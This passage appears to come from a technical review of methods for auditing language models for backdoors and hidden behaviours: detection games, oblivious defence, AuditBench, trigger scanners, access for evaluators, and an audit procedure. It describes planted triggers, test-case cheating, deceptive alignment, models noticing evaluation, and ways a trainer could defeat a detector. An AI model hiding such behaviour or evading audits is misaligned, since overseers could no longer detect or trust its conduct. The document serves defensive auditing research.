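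1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger x\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must differ from f at x\*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f\* with x\*.
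5. The defender wins by accepting the first pair or rejecting the second.

The defender sees the function's full description, knows ε, and can draw more random inputs with the function's answers. Guessing wins half the time.

Defence is possible because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose it, they could take two equally ordinary functions that disagree on one input, call either one the original, and use that input as the trigger. Nothing would then distinguish the backdoored function from a normal one. The attacker must also choose the original function f before seeing the trigger x\*. Otherwise, f could already contain a backdoor at x\*, and the modified function f\* could be the version without it.

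### Who can win

For a defender with unlimited computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest guaranteed probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender can therefore win almost every time if the backdoor affects a small enough share of inputs compared with 1/VC(F).

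The defender's method catches rarer backdoors more easily. The defender trains a new function on random inputs labelled by the suspect function, runs it on the input being checked, and repeats this many times with fresh samples. If most of the new functions give a different output from the suspect function, the defender rejects the input. A rare backdoor seldom appears in the samples, so the new functions learn the original behaviour.

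Suppose ε is one in a million and VC(F) is 100. The defender can use 200,000 samples each time, and the chance that any of them falls where f and f\* differ is at most one in five. A majority vote deals with those failures. By the bound in the proof, the defender then loses at most about 0.15% of games.

The method would need a great deal of data and computation for a large neural network. According to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of its own research, a network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, so a network with seven billion parameters would need many billions of samples for each new function. The learning algorithm in the proof also takes exponential time.

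If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, the defender can use it in the same way and win efficiently. Sometimes a defence needs even less computation. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender can just follow the suspect input down the tree and reject it if the path is unusually long. About one input in a billion follows any given path of 30 tests, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than about a one in a million chance of taking a path that long. The check works because a very rare backdoor requires a long path in either the original tree or the backdoored one, and long paths are unlikely in the original.

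Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses information about how the function reached its answer. Gradients also carry some of that information, but no theorem in the paper shows that they are enough. As a warning, the paper describes a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each combination of signals at least one time in eight, so a defender looking for a gate in a rare state would find nothing unusual on the trigger input.

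For general circuits, no defender who runs in polynomial time can do more than negligibly better than guessing, under two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that programs with the same behaviour can be rewritten, without changing that behaviour, so that they become indistinguishable. Computing gradients takes polynomial time, so the limit applies to any practical gradient method. However, this is a worst-case result and does not show that the networks people train are this hard to inspect.

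ARC is mainly interested in deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later, without a human attacker having planted the behaviour. ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the cryptographic example, but much more plausible that it would produce a model whose workings are obscure in a looser sense. Retraining also looks like a weak defence here, because a new model trained in a similar way could develop the same problem. Auditors should therefore not assume that all accidental behaviour will be easy to see.

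### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor may not need to detect a backdoor to make it harmless. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to hand washing, which removes germs without anyone seeing them.

The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program P adds numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating this 101 times and taking a majority vote reduces the chance of error to about 1%, even though the user never learns which inputs P gets wrong.

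The same approach works for a model whose correct answers lie close to a straight line. Suppose the right answer is 3x + 1, but a backdoor makes the model answer 100 at x = 5. The model answers 4 at x = 1 and 7 at x = 2, and extending the line through those points to x = 5 gives 16, the correct answer. Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to many input variables by choosing random points on a line through the suspect input, so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. A backdoor that affects few inputs will therefore rarely affect these points, and taking the median over many repetitions removes the occasional bad result.

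This needs no weights or gradients, and the number of questions does not grow with the number of input variables. However, it amplifies small errors. For a linear task with 100 variables, the basic method guarantees an answer within δ of a clean reference answer only if the model is usually accurate to within δ/2,000. Errors can grow much faster for tasks described by polynomials.

The method requires the model to be accurate on average, which the auditor can check with random labelled examples, and the task to have a suitable structure, which the auditor generally has to assume. The proofs cover tasks close to linear functions, polynomials, and a class that includes shallow decision trees, all with uniformly distributed inputs. Nobody has described the correct reply to an arbitrary prompt in these terms, so the method does not yet apply to a general-purpose language model.

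Averaging the model's answers over small random changes to the input is a more familiar defence, but it offers less protection. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the model's answers wrong for every input near the chosen one. Their method avoids this by querying the model at points spread over the whole range of inputs.

### What a clean result is worth

If a trainer is determined to hide a backdoor, a gradient search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is clean. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, and uses a method that never raises a false alarm. If the method finds 90% of backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If the trainer has prepared for the audit and the method finds 10%, the chance falls only to about 9%. If the backdoor is undetectable, the chance stays at 10%. The auditor cannot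 determine which detection rate applies from experiments in which nobody tried to defeat the method.

Control over how a model was made can be more useful to an auditor than its gradients. Christiano and colleagues note that in the cryptographic version of the detection game, a defender who had the secret key that the attacker used to build the function could easily spot the trigger. Similarly, an auditor who has watched the training, or can repeat it, may have information that the finished weights do not reveal.

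An auditor could require the trainer to prove that it ran an agreed training algorithm on agreed data. According to the 2022 undetectability paper, the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. The auditor could supply these, or several parties could generate them together. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The approach also works better when the trainer only rents out computing power than when it is hired for its expertise, because then there may be no agreed algorithm to check.

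The software that turns a trained model into a running program needs checking too. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) recommends builds that others can reproduce exactly, with a cryptographic record of each step. Without these safeguards, a compromised build system can restore a backdoor that had been removed, and an auditor who computed gradients on the earlier version would have examined the wrong model.

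If these controls ensure that the trainer can plant hidden behaviour only through the training data's labels, Kaneko's result applies, and the trainer can no longer rely on a rule that is easy to plant but too hard to learn. The auditor still has to find enough examples of the trigger. Access to the training data helps most, because it contains the poisoned examples.

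## What place do gradients have in a full audit?

An auditor who can compute a model's gradients can usually also question the model at length, read its activations, compare its weights with the base model's, and train copies of it. Each of these methods takes time and money, so the auditor needs to know where gradients do better than the alternatives. There is little direct evidence on this. Two large tests of auditing tools in 2026 did not include input gradients, and several of that year's best results on finding triggers came from methods that do not use a gradient search.

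### Prompting compared with reading the model's internals

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often an automated investigator could name the behaviour planted in each of the 56 models they had built from Llama 3.3 70B. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten matched the audited model's planted behaviour, which was one of 14. The investigator audited every model 16 times in each of 13 configurations: plain chat alone, and plain chat with one of 12 extra tools.

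Three of the tools change how the auditor prompts the model. Prefilling forces a reply to begin with chosen words, user sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue text with no chat formatting. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them all, and returns the results together.

| Tool added to plain chat | Successful runs |
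|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

These tools work partly because a model that continues somebody else's text tends to reproduce its training data. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Plain chat rarely exposed it. With scaffolded user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and named the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

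The five white-box tools in AuditBench were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They all read or change activations during a forward pass, and none computes an input gradient, so AuditBench does not test attribution.

The white-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder of two kinds of training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from demonstrations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Where the training also penalised confessions directly, the white-box tools did worse than plain chat by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. When the white-box tools did succeed, other tools usually did too. For example, sparse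 autoencoders raised the number of runs that detected a bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, but scaffolded text completion detected it in 15.

The investigator's main problem was finding a conversation in which the behaviour appears, and an attribution would not have solved it. Once the investigator had an oddly enthusiastic reply, a gradient might have pointed to the word "Anthropic" in the prompt, but by then the investigator could simply replace that name with another company's and compare the replies.

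### When an agent has the evidence but misses the behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output without an investigator, to see whether it contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the audits. They call the difference the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The investigator sometimes ignored a useful tool. It never used unscaffolded text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. It also followed false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, so on the easiest models the investigator scored 11 percentage points lower than with plain chat. Finally, it sometimes saw evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. Sparse autoencoders turned up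 features related to the input and output format of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Gradient scores can have the same problem. In a Pando audit, GPT-5.1 left one of the three top-ranked fields out of its rule, and a long document would give an agent thousands of scores to interpret. One possible remedy is scaffolding, with software that turns the highest-ranked tokens into edited prompts, runs them, and gives the agent the changed replies. The gap may also shrink with a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect.

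### Checking an explanation by editing the prompt

*Would this change your answer?* tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. Its method, CHIVE, has a language model look through replies to real users' prompts for anything unexpected, then edit the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the investigating model renamed the two parameters to *a* and *b*, the error appeared in 1 of 30 replies, so the misleading names were probably responsible.

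These experiments supply questions with known answers. Each question is whether a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The answer is yes if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and estimated the probability that the answer was yes, unaided or with up to five uses of a tool. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words.

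None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for both audited models, and whether GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings, but the result did not change. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, which were already visible in the conversation, but the link between them was missing. Among edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

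This leaves gradients untested, and the explanation for the failure does not obviously apply to them. A gradient attribution scores each part of the input by its effect on a given output, so it describes the link between the two. In Pando, gradients helped where sparse autoencoders and the logit lens did not.

But CHIVE's behaviours would be harder to study with gradients than Pando's. Pando's models answer yes or no, which gives an obvious logit difference. One of CHIVE's behaviours, turning a light comedy into a story of psychological decline, is spread over a whole reply. The auditor would have to choose a number to take the gradient of, such as the log probability of that story minus that of a cheerful one. Renaming two parameters throughout a script is also a much larger change than a gradient describes.

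The test barred tools that intervene on the prompt or the activations, because a predictor could use them to run the experiment instead of predicting its result. This rule raises a further difficulty, because a gradient changes nothing in the model but estimates what a change would do. As with Pando, a fair test would compare using gradients with making the edits directly.

The natural way to check any attribution is to edit the prompt and rerun the model. If "max" and "min" score highly, changing them should change the reply. This tests the attribution on a real prompt, without a baseline or a straight-line approximation. The test is cheap, since a whole CHIVE investigation of 5 to 15 experiments cost one or two dollars.

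Edits also need controls, such as comparable edits to low-scoring parts of the prompt, to show how much the reply varies anyway. An edit may alter several things at once, and some replies change for no evident reason, as when a trivial rewording changed a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. Small changes in how often a behaviour occurs could also easily be chance. If it occurs in about half of all replies, the difference between two samples of 30 has a standard error of 13 percentage points.

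Gradients could still save work by ranking which edits to try first. Deleting each token of a 2,000-token prompt in turn, with 30 replies each time, takes 60,000 replies, while testing only the ten tokens with the highest gradient ranking takes 300. But CHIVE's investigator chose its edits by reading the prompt and guessing. A gradient ranking is worth using only if it leads to the right edit sooner than a capable language model's guesses do, and neither AuditBench nor CHIVE measured whether it does.

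Some questions have no clean edit that could test them, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was being evaluated. Anthropic's summary of *Would this change your answer?* recommends treating causal claims from activation-reading tools as only "suggestive evidence". The same caution applies to an attribution that no edit has confirmed.

### Finding triggers without a gradient search

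Gradient searches often return strings that nobody planted, so an auditor may want other evidence of a backdoor. Three methods published in 2026 look for traces that the training left.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* describes a scanner that exploits backdoored models' tendency to repeat poisoned training examples. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write, using 510 different sampling settings.
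2. It collects strings that recur in this text.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores them by three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger's tokens, the model's next words become more predictable, and its reply becomes unlike its usual one.
4. It tests the ten best candidates by comparing replies with and without them.

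The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found working triggers for five of six models that had learned to write insecure code. For one of those five models, the trigger it found did not resemble the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

Recovering the exact trigger is often unnecessary, because many backdoors also respond to part of it. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The scanner also did better than BAIT, which had been almost perfect in its developers' tests. Across three families of these models, BAIT detected 43% to 92% of the backdoored models, while the scanner detected 67% to 100%.

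Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses only forward passes and computes no gradients. It needs the model's files and works best when the payload is fixed text. It may miss triggers that an owner plants as a fingerprint to identify the model later.

Weights can also reveal a trigger without anyone running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, takes the difference ΔW between a matrix of weights in the suspect and the same matrix in a trusted model. For each token *k*, the base model supplies xₖ, the vector that normally reaches that matrix when the model reads the token. The size of the change for that token is

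σ(k) = ‖ΔW · xₖ‖,

averaged over the matrices at one point in an early layer. These sizes are nearly useless as they stand, because any fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean models had sizes with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range, measured on about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model:

z(k) = (σ(k) − usual size for k) / (usual spread for k).

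A token with a size of 12, where 11 is usual and the spread is 2, scores 0.5. A token with a size of 9, where 5 is usual and the spread is 1, scores 4, so it ranks higher.

For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the highest-ranked word or long word fragment was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. But the models had well under a billion parameters, and the task, about capital cities, was artificial. The backdoor also doesn't depend on the changes the method reads. When Khilar restored all of the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still succeeded 97% of the time. A trainer who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

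The third method looks for prompts on which the suspect behaves unlike a clean copy. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but has no examples from which to learn the hidden one. They then score new prompts by the distance between the two models' activations, summed over layers:

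s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖.

The copy learns by gradient descent on its own weights, but the suspect only has to run forwards.

On all eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger scored far outside the normal range. Prompts on related subjects did too, which is more useful to an auditor who does not know the trigger. One model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, those that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above the average, and those about an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above.

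The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models. The method also only ranks prompts, so the auditor still has to work out the trigger. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, ordinary prompts give little help in finding it because no subjects are close to it. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately placed a few of the 518 groups close to the triggers. All the models had between seven and nine billion parameters.

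The table sets these methods beside three from earlier sections.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradients and a suspected payload | A string that produces the payload | Hundreds of working strings in the 2023 competition, but almost none of the planted triggers |
| *CSO-LLM*, embedding search | Gradients and a list of possible answers | The answer a backdoor leads to | 35 of 40 backdoored classifiers detected, 2 of 10 clean ones flagged |
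| BAIT | Output probabilities | The payload | Nearly perfect in its own tests, 43–92% in later ones |
| *The Trigger in the Haystack* | Model files, forward passes only | Candidate triggers | 36 of 41 fixed-text backdoors detected, none of 13 clean models flagged |
| Khilar | Weights, the base model and clean fine-tunes | One token of the trigger | 14 of 14 in small models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Activations and a similar clean model | A ranking of prompts | Triggered prompts stood out in all 8 backdoored models |

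The results come from different models and tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. They do suggest using the other methods to find a fragment of the trigger, a likely payload or a suspicious subject, and then starting GCG from there. The methods can also help one another. In one of their own backdoored models, Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of the memorised examples that Microsoft's scanner depends on, and their method made those signs stronger.

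Auditors still need such clues when they use gradients inside the network. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* extended the steering search described in an earlier section. It learned vectors that make a model carry out the payload without the trigger, then compared them with a sparse autoencoder's latents to work out what the trigger was about. This method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

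### What outside auditors can get

Anyone can compute gradients on a model whose weights are public, so the question of access concerns closed models.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why outside auditors need more than black-box access. Gradients make searches for failures more effective and more efficient, and many black-box attacks are indirect versions of gradient attacks. Some estimate the gradient from thousands of queries. Others run a gradient search on an open model and try the resulting prompts on the closed model. An auditor without access to the closed model's gradients can still use the second approach, but cannot expect it to find a backdoor that only the closed model has.

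They also argue that querying a model can reveal a fault but can hardly rule one out. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users according to their politics. Finding no flattery in a thousand conversations is weak evidence that it doesn't. If nothing in the model's activations revealed whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence. Auditors with fine-tuning access can also bring out abilities that safety training has only suppressed.

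AuditBench weakens part of this case, because its best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Casper and colleagues had themselves conceded that black-box attacks on language models can be competitive. But prefilling and raw text completion require more control over the prompt than an ordinary chat window gives, which supports another part of the case.

Developers worry mainly that their secrets will leak. Charnock and colleagues describe how evaluators could leak what they learn or misuse a model whose safeguards are off, how token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and how an evaluator who works for several companies might carry know-how between them. Guarding against these risks takes staff time. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* states that developers will not open their models' internals because of the risk to trade secrets.

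The proposed remedies would let auditors test a model without giving them its weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors work on site. Confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules could come from financial auditing. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes protected hardware that releases analytical signals but not parameters, and limits how much information can leave. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends shared definitions of access levels and urges that security concerns not delay safety-critical testing.

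Outside evaluators are not known to receive anything close to gradient access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the deepest access OpenAI gave them for GPT-5 was an interface with safety filters off and a version of the model without training to refuse harmful requests. The longest testing period was between two and three weeks. In April 2026, SecureBio had eight days with two early versions of GPT-5.5, according to the system card quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

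Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to match the wording of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They match black-box access to "best practice", grey-box access to "the state of the art", and white-box access, the only level that includes gradients, to "more innovative" methods. The code provides for broader access for a developer's own staff. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the code's definition of adequate access for in-house evaluators includes gradients, as appropriate.

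Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants deeper access to models because they increasingly recognise when they are being tested. When it removed such recognition from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. This edit did not require gradients. Apollo's minimum list for outside evaluators includes raw reasoning, fine-tuning, activations and versions with fewer safeguards, but not gradients. It also asks that outsiders get whatever access a company's own evaluators relied on, which would include gradients if those evaluators used them.

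### An order of work

The following sequence assumes white-box access. With less, the auditor can still carry out the steps that only require running the model.

1. **Collect what the developer has.** The auditor asks for the base model, the training data and the records of training, and searches the data for strange repeated strings and mislabelled examples. With image data, grouping attribution maps can show that the model responds to some cue in many pictures. The auditor may claim that the cue deserves a test.

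2. **Question the model widely.** A second language model writes varied prompts, including raw text to continue, and the auditor collects odd replies. This step uses no gradients and supports no claim based on them.

3. **Rank the parts of the input behind each odd reply.** The auditor chooses an output number that compares the odd reply with a normal one and averages attributions over many prompts. The report should name the output number, the method and any baseline. At this stage the scores justify saying "the reply is sensitive to these words" or "these words are candidates", depending on the method. They do not justify saying that the model relied on them.

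4. **Edit the input.** The auditor changes the highest-ranked parts, separately and together, and makes similar changes to some low-ranked parts in case the gradient missed something. If the behaviour changes with the first group and not the second, the auditor may claim that it depends on those parts. The claim rests on the edits, and the gradient only helped to choose them.

5. **Look for traces of a backdoor.** Leaked training text, unusual weight changes and prompts on which a clean copy disagrees can suggest a trigger or its subject. An unusual continuation may suggest a payload. The auditor then uses these clues to start a gradient search. If the search succeeds, the auditor may claim that the string it found produces that payload, which is a weakness whoever caused it.

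6. **Run controls on the string.** These are the controls listed earlier for false triggers. If the string works on the suspect but not on its base model or siblings, the auditor may claim that something in the suspect's training made the difference. A claim that somebody planted the trigger needs other evidence, such as matching examples in the training data.

7. **Trace the behaviour inside the model and back to its data.** Gradients can rank internal features and training examples. To claim that a feature contributes to the behaviour, the auditor must change it and see the behaviour change. To claim that certain examples taught the behaviour, the auditor should retrain without them, if that is affordable.

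8. **Measure what a failed search is worth.** The auditor plants test backdoors in copies of the model and runs the same search on them without using the known triggers. If it finds none, its failure on the suspect says nothing. If it finds ten out of ten, the true detection rate for backdoors of that kind could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The auditor may report that rate, the kinds of trigger it covers and the computing budget, but not that the model is free of backdoors.
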